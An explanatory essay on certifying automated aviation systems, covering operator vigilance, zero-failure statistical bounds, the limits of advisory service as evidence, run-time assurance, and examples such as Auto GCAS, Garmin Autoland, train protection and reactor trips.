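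Most participants in these experiments were students, and the effect may not carry over to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for it with expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The operators used computerised procedures automated to varying degrees, and more automation did not make them worse at handling a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

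Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant stuck, but the computerised procedures kept working, so the operators never had to manage without them. They also pointed out that only eight crews took part in each condition, that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the critics stood by their conclusion.

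The objection about the valve seems correct, since help with managing a fault could easily improve performance as long as the help keeps working. But the flaw in that test of professionals doesn't make experiments on students evidence about professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to real work. None of the 18 experiments trained participants with automation failures beforehand, so they don't show how well people cope after the kind of preparation an airline could provide.

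### What a better system does to the total

A simple model shows why a falling catch rate matters:

residual failure rate = system failure rate × (1 − catch probability)

The catch probability is the chance that the operator notices a failure, understands it and corrects it in time. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| System fails once in | Operator catches | Uncorrected failures per 100,000 hours |
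| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 1 |
| 50,000 hours | 10% | 1.8 |
| 100,000 hours | 10% | 0.9 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and pilots catch 90% of these errors. One error then gets through every 100,000 hours. If engineers make the detector ten times more reliable, but pilots come to rely on it and catch only 10% of its errors, 0.9 errors get through every 100,000 hours. The pilots' reduced vigilance offsets nearly all of the engineers' improvement, so the rate of uncaught errors falls by only 10%.

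If the detector becomes only five times better and the pilots' catch rate still falls from 90% to 10%, 1.8 errors get through, so the better detector is more dangerous. To break even, the detector has to improve ninefold, because pilots now miss nine times as large a share of the errors. People who want to skip supervised automation worry about improvements smaller than that. With larger improvements, the danger falls again. Even if pilots caught nothing, a detector twenty times better than the original would let through half as many errors as before.

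The experiments don't establish that catch rates fall this far, or how they change as failures become rarer. A pilot who practises failures in a simulator and gets a clear warning might keep most of the original 90%, and nearly all of the tenfold improvement would then remain. The model also leaves out the harm pilots do by overriding correct automation, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen, and the good they do in situations unrelated to detector errors.

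To use the formula, a certifier would have to measure the catch probability, which gets harder as the system improves. At one failure in 100,000 hours, a fleet flying a million hours a year would experience about ten failures a year. Ten failures could be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 10%, but not reliably from one of 70%, and only if someone recorded the failures that pilots caught as well as those they missed. Simulators can produce as many failures as needed, but pilots in a simulator expect trouble. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images during normal work, which tests the screeners and gives them something to find. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. If the detector controls the aeroplane, a planted failure would also make the aeroplane turn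 with passengers on board.

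## What service as an adviser can prove about a system in command

If a certifier can't count on pilots to catch the traffic detector's errors, the safety case depends on how often the detector fails. Supporters of staging expect to measure that rate during the advisory years. An airline fleet accumulates flight hours quickly, but rarely quickly enough to measure how often the most serious failures occur, and a pilot was flying during all of those hours.

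### How many hours without a failure

Suppose the detector has the same small chance λ of failing dangerously in every hour, independently of every other hour. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn). If λ were so high that a clean record of this length would turn up less than 5% of the time, an engineer can reject that value with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence, gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves open:

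λ < −ln(1 − C) / n

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n.

The limit for a major failure condition is less than one failure in 100,000 hours, so the detector must run for 300,000 hours without such a failure to show that it meets the limit. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in a year. For a catastrophic condition, the limit is one in a billion hours, which requires 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) puts the industry's traffic at roughly 40 million commercial flights a year. If every flight lasted two hours and carried the detector, accumulating 3 billion hours would take nearly 40 years.

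Both totals assume no failures. A single failure raises the 300,000 hours to about 474,000. A detector that only just meets the limit, averaging one failure in 100,000 hours, has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 hours and so not passing the test. Even a detector with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would not pass about a quarter of the time.

Counting dangerous encounters instead of hours doesn't shorten the test. In the earlier example, a collision course that nothing else would resolve arose once in 100,000 hours, and the detector was allowed to miss one such aircraft in 10,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes 30,000 of these encounters, which again means 3 billion hours.

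Ordinary traffic is much more common than traffic on a collision course. At ten passing aircraft an hour, a detector is exposed to 30,000 in 3,000 hours. But most passing aircraft move across the image, whereas one on a collision course stays at almost the same point and grows, slowly at first. Software that relied on movement to detect traffic could therefore do badly on aircraft on a collision course even if it did very well on ordinary traffic.

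### Two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli, of NASA, made the argument about hours in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular plan for avoiding those hours of testing, which was to write several versions of a program separately and let them vote. Three fairly reliable versions make a very reliable system if they fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could show such independence at these failure rates without the same testing. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of a pilot and a detector.

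Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if an engineer has no other reason to trust a system, t hours without failure give it about an even chance of surviving another t hours. By that reasoning, a clean record in the 6,600 hours of TCAS trials would have given the system about an even chance of running another 6,600 hours without failure. The two authors thought other kinds of evidence, including careful development, similar past products and formal proof, could each add some confidence, but not enough to establish a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

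Certifiers approve conventional flight-critical software anyway, on the strength of its development process, but that substitute is weaker for a neural network.

### Adding evidence from before service

When a detector enters service, its developer already has test results and design reviews, which Bayesian methods can combine with operating hours. The usual method needs a full probability distribution for the failure rate, drawn up before service begins. Few engineers could defend the exact shape of that distribution, and at very low failure rates the shape can determine the result.

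In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues gave this sort of reasoning a formal basis in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

In a simple version, the engineer starts with confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε. After n hours without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than some larger figure p is at least:

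θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − ε)n))

The least favourable distribution puts all the good cases at ε and all the bad ones just above p, where a bad system is most likely to have a clean record by luck.

If the engineer is 90% confident that the detector fails no more than once in a million hours, about 83,000 hours without a failure give 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. With no prior evidence, that would take 300,000 hours. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, an engineer who starts with 90% confidence in a rate of one in 10 billion still needs about 830 million hours without a failure. If the fleet flies only a million, they add almost nothing, since the engineer must begin with 94.996% confidence in the lower rate to finish with 95% confidence in the limit.

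The method is conservative only about the prior. It still assumes that the failure rate is constant, that hours are independent, that every failure was recorded, and that the evidence for the prior doesn't include the same hours. It also assumes that future use will resemble past use, which is no longer true once an adviser is connected to the controls, however many advisory hours it has accumulated.

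### From missed images to missed signs

Assuming independence also causes trouble on a much smaller scale. In the airport-sign example, Pai starts with the safety target, which allows the warning system to miss a sign in no more than two taxi operations in 10,000, and works down to the neural network. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If misses are independent and the network misses the sign in 10% of images, the system will fail to confirm it only about once in 20,000 times, well within the target.

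Successive images aren't independent, as Pai acknowledges. They show the same sign in the same light, and a fixed network tends to give similar answers to similar images. In the extreme case where all 12 answers agree, the system misses one sign in ten. Pai therefore uses the independence assumption only to set the requirement, and tells developers to verify the finished system on realistic sequences.

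Service recordings are a good source of realistic sequences, but they contain less information than their size suggests. Pai calculated that measuring the network's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points requires about 26,000 independent images. An hour of video at ten images a second contains 36,000 images, but they may show only a few signs, and repeated images of the same sign are not independent.

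### What carries over from advice

Some of what a developer learns about a detector in advisory service remains true when the detector takes command. If it mistakes a smudge on the lens for an aircraft, that is a false detection whether the pilot or the system is flying. How often the computer restarts and how often low sun blinds the camera also don't depend on who is flying.

Shadow operation gives cleaner evidence of this kind than advice does, because the pilots can't react to outputs they never receive, but it provides no evidence of how they would use the advice. Both methods need an independent reference, such as transponder signals, to identify aircraft the detector missed. Many gliders and balloons carry no transponder, so misses are hardest to count among the aircraft for which a camera would be most useful.

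Service also reveals gaps in the operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish between conditions outside the declared domain, conditions inside it that the training data barely cover, and cases the network had data for but failed to learn. For a detector designed only for aeroplanes and gliders, these might be a balloon, a white glider over snow, and a common training aircraft that it keeps missing for no obvious reason. The developer might widen the domain in the first case, collect more images in the second, and change the model in the third.

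*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the domain from recordings. Each recorded set of conditions becomes a point, and a new set counts as inside the domain if it lies close enough to the existing points. Near-identical records merge into one, so a thousand flights over the same valley on clear mornings don't enlarge the domain. This is useful because a large total of flight hours can cover a narrow range of conditions. But a domain derived from advisory flights describes the places and attitudes into which pilots took the aircraft, which may not include all those into which the system would take it when in command.

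### What the pilot keeps out of the record

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes how Pomerleau trained a neural network to imitate human drivers steering a van. The drivers stayed near the middle of the lane, so the network got no examples of recovering from the drift towards the edge that its own small errors would cause. Pomerleau had to create those examples by shifting the camera images and calculating the steering needed to recover.

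Watching a detector that only advises leaves the same gap in the evidence. If the detector would have turned too late, the pilot has already turned, and the recording from then on shows the pilot's flight rather than the one the detector would have flown. Hodge and colleagues use the term covariate shift for a change in how often different inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same. They list environmental changes and faulty sensors among its causes. A detector that flies the aircraft adds another cause, because its own turns determine what the camera films next.

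Pilots also correct errors without leaving a trace. A pilot who spots a glider early and steers away may never bring it within the detector's range, so nobody learns that the detector would have missed it. If she ignores a bad recommendation to turn, the log looks the same as if she had been slow to follow a good one.

Even a complete log of accidents and close calls records only the combined performance of the system and its pilots. One uncorrected error in 100,000 hours could come from a detector that errs once in 10,000 hours and pilots who catch 90% of its errors, or from one that errs once in 1,000 hours and pilots who catch 99%. If the pilots stopped checking, uncorrected errors would be ten times as frequent with the second detector as with the first. The combined record can also make a system look worse than it is. TCAS would have looked better if some pilots had not responded late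 or weakly to its advice.

### A good adviser that fails in command

A hypothetical detector advises the pilots of light aeroplanes for 300,000 hours. Another aircraft approaches head-on about once every 10,000 hours, or about 30 times in total. Each time, the detector promptly reports the traffic and recommends a right turn. The pilot looks up, finds the other aircraft and keeps turning until it has passed. With no failures in 300,000 hours, the developer can claim a failure rate below one per 100,000 hours.

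However, the detector can't find traffic while its own aeroplane is banked, because nearly all its training images showed a level horizon. The recordings contain these misses, but nobody counted them as failures, since a pilot who has the traffic in sight no longer needs the display.

The developer now connects the detector to the autopilot, with a rule that the aeroplane returns to its route after five seconds without traffic. Another aircraft appears two kilometres ahead. The gap is closing at 100 metres per second, so the two will meet in 20 seconds if the other pilot does nothing.

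| Time | What the aeroplane does | What the detector reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 seconds | Banks right, away from the traffic | Nothing, because the aeroplane is banked |
| 5 to 15 seconds | Banks left, back towards its route | Nothing |
| 15 to 20 seconds | Banks right to line up with the route | Nothing |
| 20 seconds | Levels its wings on its original track | Traffic, at the moment of collision |

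The aeroplane passes through level flight between turns, but too briefly for the detector to confirm a target. The network produces the same outputs as it would have in advisory service, but the system now fails in every head-on encounter. It therefore fails once in 10,000 hours, ten times the highest rate that the advisory record seemed to allow.

A competent developer with a simulator would find this fault in an afternoon. Faults that depend on a rarer sequence of the system's own actions would take longer to find, and the advisory hours would help just as little.

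### Ways to narrow the gap

Developers can learn more from the advisory period by recording every disagreement between pilot and detector, including aircraft that only one of them found. Comparing the two sets of reports lets developers estimate how many aircraft both missed. Suppose that in a trial the pilots report 80 aircraft and the detector 90, with 72 on both lists. The pilots found 72 of the detector's 90, or 80%. If pilots and detector miss aircraft independently, the pilots' 80 reports are also about 80% of all the aircraft, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 98, so both missed about two. That estimate would be too low if haze hid the same aircraft from both.

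Developers can also replay recorded images through a new version of the detector to check, with little effort, whether an update has broken something. Replay can't show what happens after the new version makes a different turn, because the recorded images still come from the old path. Testing that requires a simulator that moves the aircraft as the detector commands and generates new images to match. The result then depends on whether the network responds to generated images as it does to real ones.

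Valentin and colleagues partly tested whether a vision network relies on features that remain stable when the source of its images changes. They trained a network to find the corners of a runway, using images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They then sorted the network's internal features by whether they responded alike across all four sources, as a feature for a runway edge should, or varied with the image's appearance. The network's final step relied almost entirely on the stable features. This is encouraging, but consistency across four artificial sources doesn't establish that the features would respond the same way to images from a real camera in the rain.

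A limited release lets the developer observe the consequences of the detector's commands while little is at stake, for example on drones over empty ground or in staged encounters with a safety pilot on board. These trials are good at exposing gross faults like the one in the banked turn. The zero-failure bound still applies, so 300 encounters without a failure show only that the detector fails in fewer than about one in 100.

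Updates can undo much of the progress because a retrained network is, strictly, a new system with no hours in service. If a fleet flies 25,000 hours a month and the developer updates the detector every month, the record of any one version can never support a claimed failure rate lower than about one in 8,300 hours. A developer can argue that the new version is no worse than the old one and carry some confidence over, but must provide separate evidence for that. Freezing the model for a year would produce a stronger record but leave known faults in service for longer.

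Monitoring after release catches some of what the earlier evidence missed. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any breach of its safety requirements, because a breach can invalidate the safety case on which the approval rested. Valentin and colleagues built a monitor that discards the network's answer when too few of the relevant features are active, even if the weather and lighting are within the declared limits. It scored 0.96 on a test set they constructed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar monitor might have flagged the blindness in the banked turn, but the autopilot would still have needed a safe response, such as holding the turn.

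### What regulators give credit for

Regulators already accept service experience within limits, as the FAA does for major failure conditions. DO-178C, the current version of the software standard, allows credit for service history if the applicant can show, among other things, that the earlier operating environment was relevant and that users reported problems reliably. An applicant moving the detector from a display to the autopilot could probably meet those requirements for false alarms and hardware faults, but would find it much harder to meet them for the behaviour of the whole aircraft under the detector's command.

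EASA also suggests that other aviation authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after approval, and whether validation has covered abnormal conditions and edge cases.

According to mefby, the service experience from shadow operation allowed under EASA's Proposed Issue 3 would suit claims about how often the detector finds traffic. It would be weaker support for a "net safety benefit", because a detector in shadow operation can neither prevent nor cause a collision.

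## Automation that takes control only in an emergency or within fixed limits

A developer who can't show that the traffic detector is safe in command of a whole flight could ask for much narrower authority, such as command for ten seconds or within a few degrees of bank. Several kinds of equipment already have authority this narrow, including Airbus's automatic response to TCAS. Narrow authority makes sense when a person has too little time to respond or nobody is able to, or when the action is so rarely harmful that waiting for consent gains little.

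Braking a train is rarely harmful. Suppose one alarm in ten is genuine, and drivers fail to respond to one genuine alarm in 20. Out of 200 alarms, 20 are genuine, and equipment that only warns the driver lets one accident through. Equipment that brakes by itself prevents that accident but also makes 180 needless stops. If the automatic action always works and false warnings cost nothing, acting does less harm than warning when

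p × h × A > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the share of alarms that are genuine, h is the chance that the person fails to respond, A is the harm of an accident and F is the harm of a needless action. With these numbers, automatic braking is better if an accident is more than 180 times as bad as a needless stop, which it plainly is. If the driver is unconscious, h is 1 and the case for automatic braking is stronger. For the traffic detector, F is much larger because a needless turn can itself cause a collision.

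### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, fixed their attention on a target or lost track of which way is up. Warnings have saved many of them, but as the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* points out, a warning doesn't help a pilot who is too disoriented or distracted to use it. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, therefore flies the recovery itself:

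1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft on the map.
2. The system scans the map ahead and reduces it to a side view of the highest ground at each distance.
3. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level with a 5 g pull, and a straight climb.
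4. When that predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over and flies the recovery.

The system can wait until the last moment because it compares the ground with the recovery path instead of the aircraft's present path. A warning system could use the same calculation, but the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details* explains that the designers of a warning system should base the predicted recovery on manoeuvres flown by pilots, not by an autopilot. Pilots take longer and vary more, so the warning has to come earlier, when many of them were about to pull up anyway. An automatic recovery system can therefore interfere with the pilot less often than a warning system.

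Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists the system's requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the highest priority, the system must inhibit itself if, for example, it can't verify which way up the aircraft is. Preventing collisions is the lowest priority because pilots will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it can't prevent collisions while it is off.

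Skoog's test team measured the safety margin as the number of seconds between the start of the automatic recovery and the moment when it would be too late to recover. Distance would have been a poorer measure, because 100 metres is a comfortable margin in a shallow descent but very little in a vertical dive. The team planned to start with a margin of at least four seconds and reduce it to three, two and then 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. An earlier research programme on a modified F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years.

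People disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override a recovery. Testers at first let them override it at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, quotes Skoog as saying that even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. The system in service still has an override. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it also shows converging chevrons on the pilot's head-up display and sounds a warning before it takes over.

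The Air Force Research Laboratory's summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin claims the highest and apparently latest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their totals leave out needless recoveries. Some individual cases are convincing, though. In one, a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the aircraft rolled upright and recovered without his input.

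The FAA VAIL Project also says that the F-16 has had no accident of this type since the Air Force installed the system. Checking that claim would require knowing whether the aircraft in each crash had Auto GCAS and whether it was working. One crash to check is a fatal night crash in Michigan in December 2020. Investigators for the U.S. Air Force (2021) blamed it on the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation and named degraded GPS tracking as a contributing factor.

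### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft when the pilot no longer can. The Air Current traces it to the loss of a Learjet whose pilots became incapacitated after the cabin lost pressure. Garmin gradually widened what its automation could do, but even the early functions acted without the pilot's consent instead of only giving advice. AIN's *Keeping the Pilot in the Loop on Flight to Autonomy* describes an earlier Garmin product that nudges the controls when the aircraft pitches or banks too far with the autopilot off. Later versions lower the nose to prevent a stall.

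The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways for Autoland to start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. Autoland also starts automatically if the pilot doesn't respond after the system detects erratic flying and stabilises the aircraft, or after a separate emergency descent mode brings the aircraft to a lower altitude. Autoland then sends a distress call and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It flies to an airport it selects based on weather, wind and runway length, lands, and stops on the runway.

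Autoland doesn't avoid other aircraft, check notices about closed runways, or detect vehicles and people on the runway. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. Nobody would accept these limits in an ordinary autopilot that flew without a pilot's attention, but without Autoland, an aircraft whose only pilot is unconscious will almost certainly crash. Even if Autoland failed in one of every ten landings, it would save the other nine flights.

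The FAA approved Autoland in 2020, first on the Piper M600 in May and then on the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry the system, including the first twin-engine jets to do so.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland had its first reported use in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (AIN, 2025) recounts that two pilots were flying a King Air from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers when the cabin lost pressure at about 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. According to the operator, the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it and were ready to take over.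 Autoland announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

The pilots were supervising automation designed to work unsupervised. That changes the standard it ought to meet, because without it two trained pilots would have had to land in difficult conditions, whereas an aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash. A system that fails once in ten landings would be a great improvement on an unconscious pilot but probably a poor substitute for these two. Their one successful landing doesn't show which standard Autoland meets, because by the zero-failure calculation it rules out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 95%.

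The false report of incapacitation also matters because controllers and rescue crews base their plans on such reports. Autoland infers the pilot's condition from how it was activated and whether she responds, so it can't distinguish a pilot who is unable to fly from one who has decided not to.

### Trains that brake and reactors that shut down

With automatic train protection, a human drives and the equipment supervises her. In the European Train Control System, an onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still slow down in time for the next stopping point or speed limit, given the gradient and the train's brakes. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer warns her and then applies the brakes. She can't simply cancel the braking, and to pass a stop signal she needs the signaller's permission and must keep to a low speed. Because she drives the whole time,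 she keeps her driving skills, although she may come to treat the warning as her cue to brake.

Congress required a similar system, positive train control, on many American lines after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008. Railways had it working on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles, by the end of 2020.

Train protection works only where railways have installed it and only if the brakes can stop the train. In 2013 a Spanish train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela at about 179 km/h, where the limit was 80, and about 80 people died. The European Train Control System ended a few kilometres before the curve, and the older system that covered the curve did not enforce the limit. In October 2024, at Talerddig in Wales, a train slid past its stopping point on slippery rails and hit another train, although its emergency brakes were on. One passenger died.

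A reactor trip system shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements such as power, pressure or coolant flow pass set limits. Designers often use four measuring channels and require two to agree, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the system cuts electricity to the mechanisms holding the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. Operators can trip the reactor at any time, but a trip must run to completion once it starts.

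Operators made up for failed automation in one American accident and overrode working automation in another. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have cut the power stayed closed after an automatic trip signal. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later, using a different mechanism in the breakers. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped and the emergency pumps started automatically, but operators who thought the system held too much water reduced the pumps' flow, and part of the core melted. The Salem operator had one simple, safe action to take, whereas those at Three Mile Island had to diagnose the plant's condition within minutes.

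Nuclear designers ask how long a plant stays safe if nobody does anything. The European utilities' common requirements for new reactors call for 30 minutes before operators must act from the control room, and an hour before anyone must act elsewhere in the plant. American rules set no single figure, but an operating company that relies on early manual action must show that its crews can complete it reliably in the time available. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay safe for 72 hours after an accident without operator action. A safety case that depended on a response within seconds, as Boeing's did for MCAS, would be very hard to defend under the 30-minute rule.

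### Run-time assurance

Train protection limits what a driver can do, and engineers can limit an untrusted computer in much the same way. This architecture is run-time assurance, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a safety filter between the main controller and the machine. It works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes a command.
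2. A monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods, checks whether the aircraft could still recover if it followed that command.
3. If so, a switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch gives control to a trusted backup, which does something simple, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
5. The untrusted controller gets control back only when the aircraft is well inside the permitted region. Otherwise, control could alternate rapidly between the two.

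This design, known as Simplex, replaces the untrusted command entirely. Another approach, active set invariance filtering, changes the command only as much as safety requires. This makes the flight smoother, but the trusted part has to do more calculation.

Run-time assurance lets a weakly assured component act because an accident would also require the monitor or backup to fail. Suppose the detector steers the aeroplane towards a forbidden region once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails once in every 100,000 of those occasions. If these failures are independent, the aeroplane enters the region once in a billion hours, which is the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic condition. Engineers could support the figure for the monitor and backup with about 300,000 simulated occasions without a failure, provided the simulations were realistic. Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on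 pilots as the backup, but engineers can test an automatic backup far more often than they can test pilots.

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for this architecture. ASTM first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard calls the untrusted part a "complex function" and focuses assurance on the parts that restrain it. A regulator still has to accept the boundary and the backup for each project. Under EASA's initial guidance, the monitor and backup would also have to be outside the learned part of the system.

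### How early the backup must take over

Suppose the detector may avoid traffic by descending, but must not take the aeroplane below a minimum height. The aeroplane descends at speed v. The monitor takes time t₁ to detect the problem, and the switch and controls take time t₂ to respond. During these two delays the aeroplane loses v(t₁ + t₂) of height.

The backup then pulls up with a net upward acceleration a. It takes v/a seconds to stop the descent, at an average speed of v/2, so the aeroplane loses another v²/2a. The height h above the minimum at which the problem begins must therefore satisfy

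h > v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/2a

The table uses a descent rate of 20 metres per second and a pull-up of 5 metres per second squared, about half a g. It also uses the five-second pilot response time that TCAS assumes.

| Stage | Automatic backup | Pilot responding to a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.5 s, 10 m | 0.5 s, 10 m |
| Switching or response | 0.5 s, 10 m | 5 s, 100 m |
| Recovery | 4 s, 40 m | 4 s, 40 m |
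| Total | 5 s, 60 m | 9.5 s, 150 m |

A warning would have to come 90 metres higher than an automatic recovery, so it would interrupt many more harmless descents. Engineers would add a margin to both heights to allow for errors in the measured height.

They also have to assume the worst possible behaviour from the untrusted controller until the switch takes effect. If that could include a descent at 30 metres per second, the automatic recovery would need 120 metres instead of 60. Limiting the rate of descent could therefore help more than making the monitor faster.

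### Safety nets for neural networks

Engineers can sometimes find all of a neural network's errors before flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of ACAS X in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Even a reduced version of the ACAS X lookup table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have half a gigabyte. A neural network can store the table's advice in much less space but gets some of it wrong.

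The team ran every entry in the table through the trained networks and saved the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the computer checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the situation isn't among them. The networks were right for 99.65% of entries in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the corrections, both systems gave the right advice for every entry. The horizontal system took up about 5 megabytes and the vertical one about 223.

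The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real altitudes and distances fall between those points, so the computer rounds to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for values between the points to future work. The systems they tested were also much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal version, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

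The method also requires a correct answer for every possible input. ACAS X has these answers in its lookup table, but nobody has a table of every image that a camera could capture. A safety net of this kind therefore can't correct the traffic detector, though it could check the choice of manoeuvre once something else had located the other aircraft.

### Where bounded authority fails

A monitor can't protect the aircraft from an error that it shares with the controller. If both use the same altimeter and it reads 100 metres too high, the monitor in the descent example will approve commands that take the aeroplane below the minimum. The limits on MCAS's authority did not protect the 737 MAX from a faulty sensor either. A safety net has a similar weakness because its advice is only correct if the position it receives is correct.

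Nuisance activations can make a system unacceptable even if it works perfectly in emergencies. Suppose an aeroplane would hit the ground once in 100,000 hours without its protection system, and the system intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours. Its pilots would experience 100 needless interventions for every rescue. Designers can reduce that number by delaying the trigger, but only as far as the timing condition allows.

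Some situations also have no safe fallback. A train can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, and a reactor needs cooling long after it has shut down. A climb to avoid the ground may lead into other traffic, so a backup that protects against one hazard may need information about others. Switching the automation off can be unsafe too. When Auto GCAS detects that its data may be unreliable, it inhibits itself. A conscious pilot is then no worse off than she would be without the system, because she was already flying the aircraft. But if she has blacked out, or there is no pilot, the aircraft loses its only protection.

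## Removing pilots from the flight deck

Airlines have already removed the flight engineer from the crew, after automation took over most of the job. Early jets such as the Boeing 707 carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and cabin-pressure systems from a separate panel. Designers gradually made these systems regulate themselves. By the early 1980s, computers also monitored the engines and showed the pilots fault messages on a screen, so nobody had to watch rows of dials.

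### From three to two

In August 1980 the FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement with the union averted a walkout and led to a presidential task force. The task force's three members had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the new generation of jets.

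In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) unanimously concluded that two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that safety did not justify a third crew member. They had observed dozens of flights from the cockpit, visited manufacturers and held ten days of hearings. They said only that two pilots could "potentially" fly the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310 safely, which were not yet in service.

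Their best evidence was that two-pilot jets had been in American service since the mid-1960s. In 1980 these aircraft made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures, and no American airline had a fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights. That year alone proves little, because about 1.7 million two-pilot flights without a fatal accident rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above one in 560,000, and the three-person crews had no fatal accidents either. The previous 15 years of service were more informative.

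ALPA argued that a third crew member eased the pilots' workload at busy times, watched for traffic and could help if a pilot collapsed. It also criticised the FAA's tests for neglecting mental workload and for using test pilots instead of airline pilots. Supporters of two-person crews replied that an engineer with little to do could become bored and distract the others. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

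This history is often cited as a precedent for removing one of the two remaining pilots, but the cases differ in two ways. The task force could compare two-person and three-person crews in similar jets, whereas no airline has flown large jets with one pilot. Two pilots can also check each other's work, and either can fly the aircraft alone if the other falls ill. A single pilot would have nobody else on the flight deck to catch a mistake or take over.

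### One pilot awake

Manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce the crew. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and both are at the controls for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from departure to arrival. European rules currently require two pilots on all airline jets and on aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats.

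Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for the cruise version between 2019 and 2022. Forbes BiH's Bosnian-language article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* describes a joint project by Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific that aimed to reduce long-haul crews by 2025.

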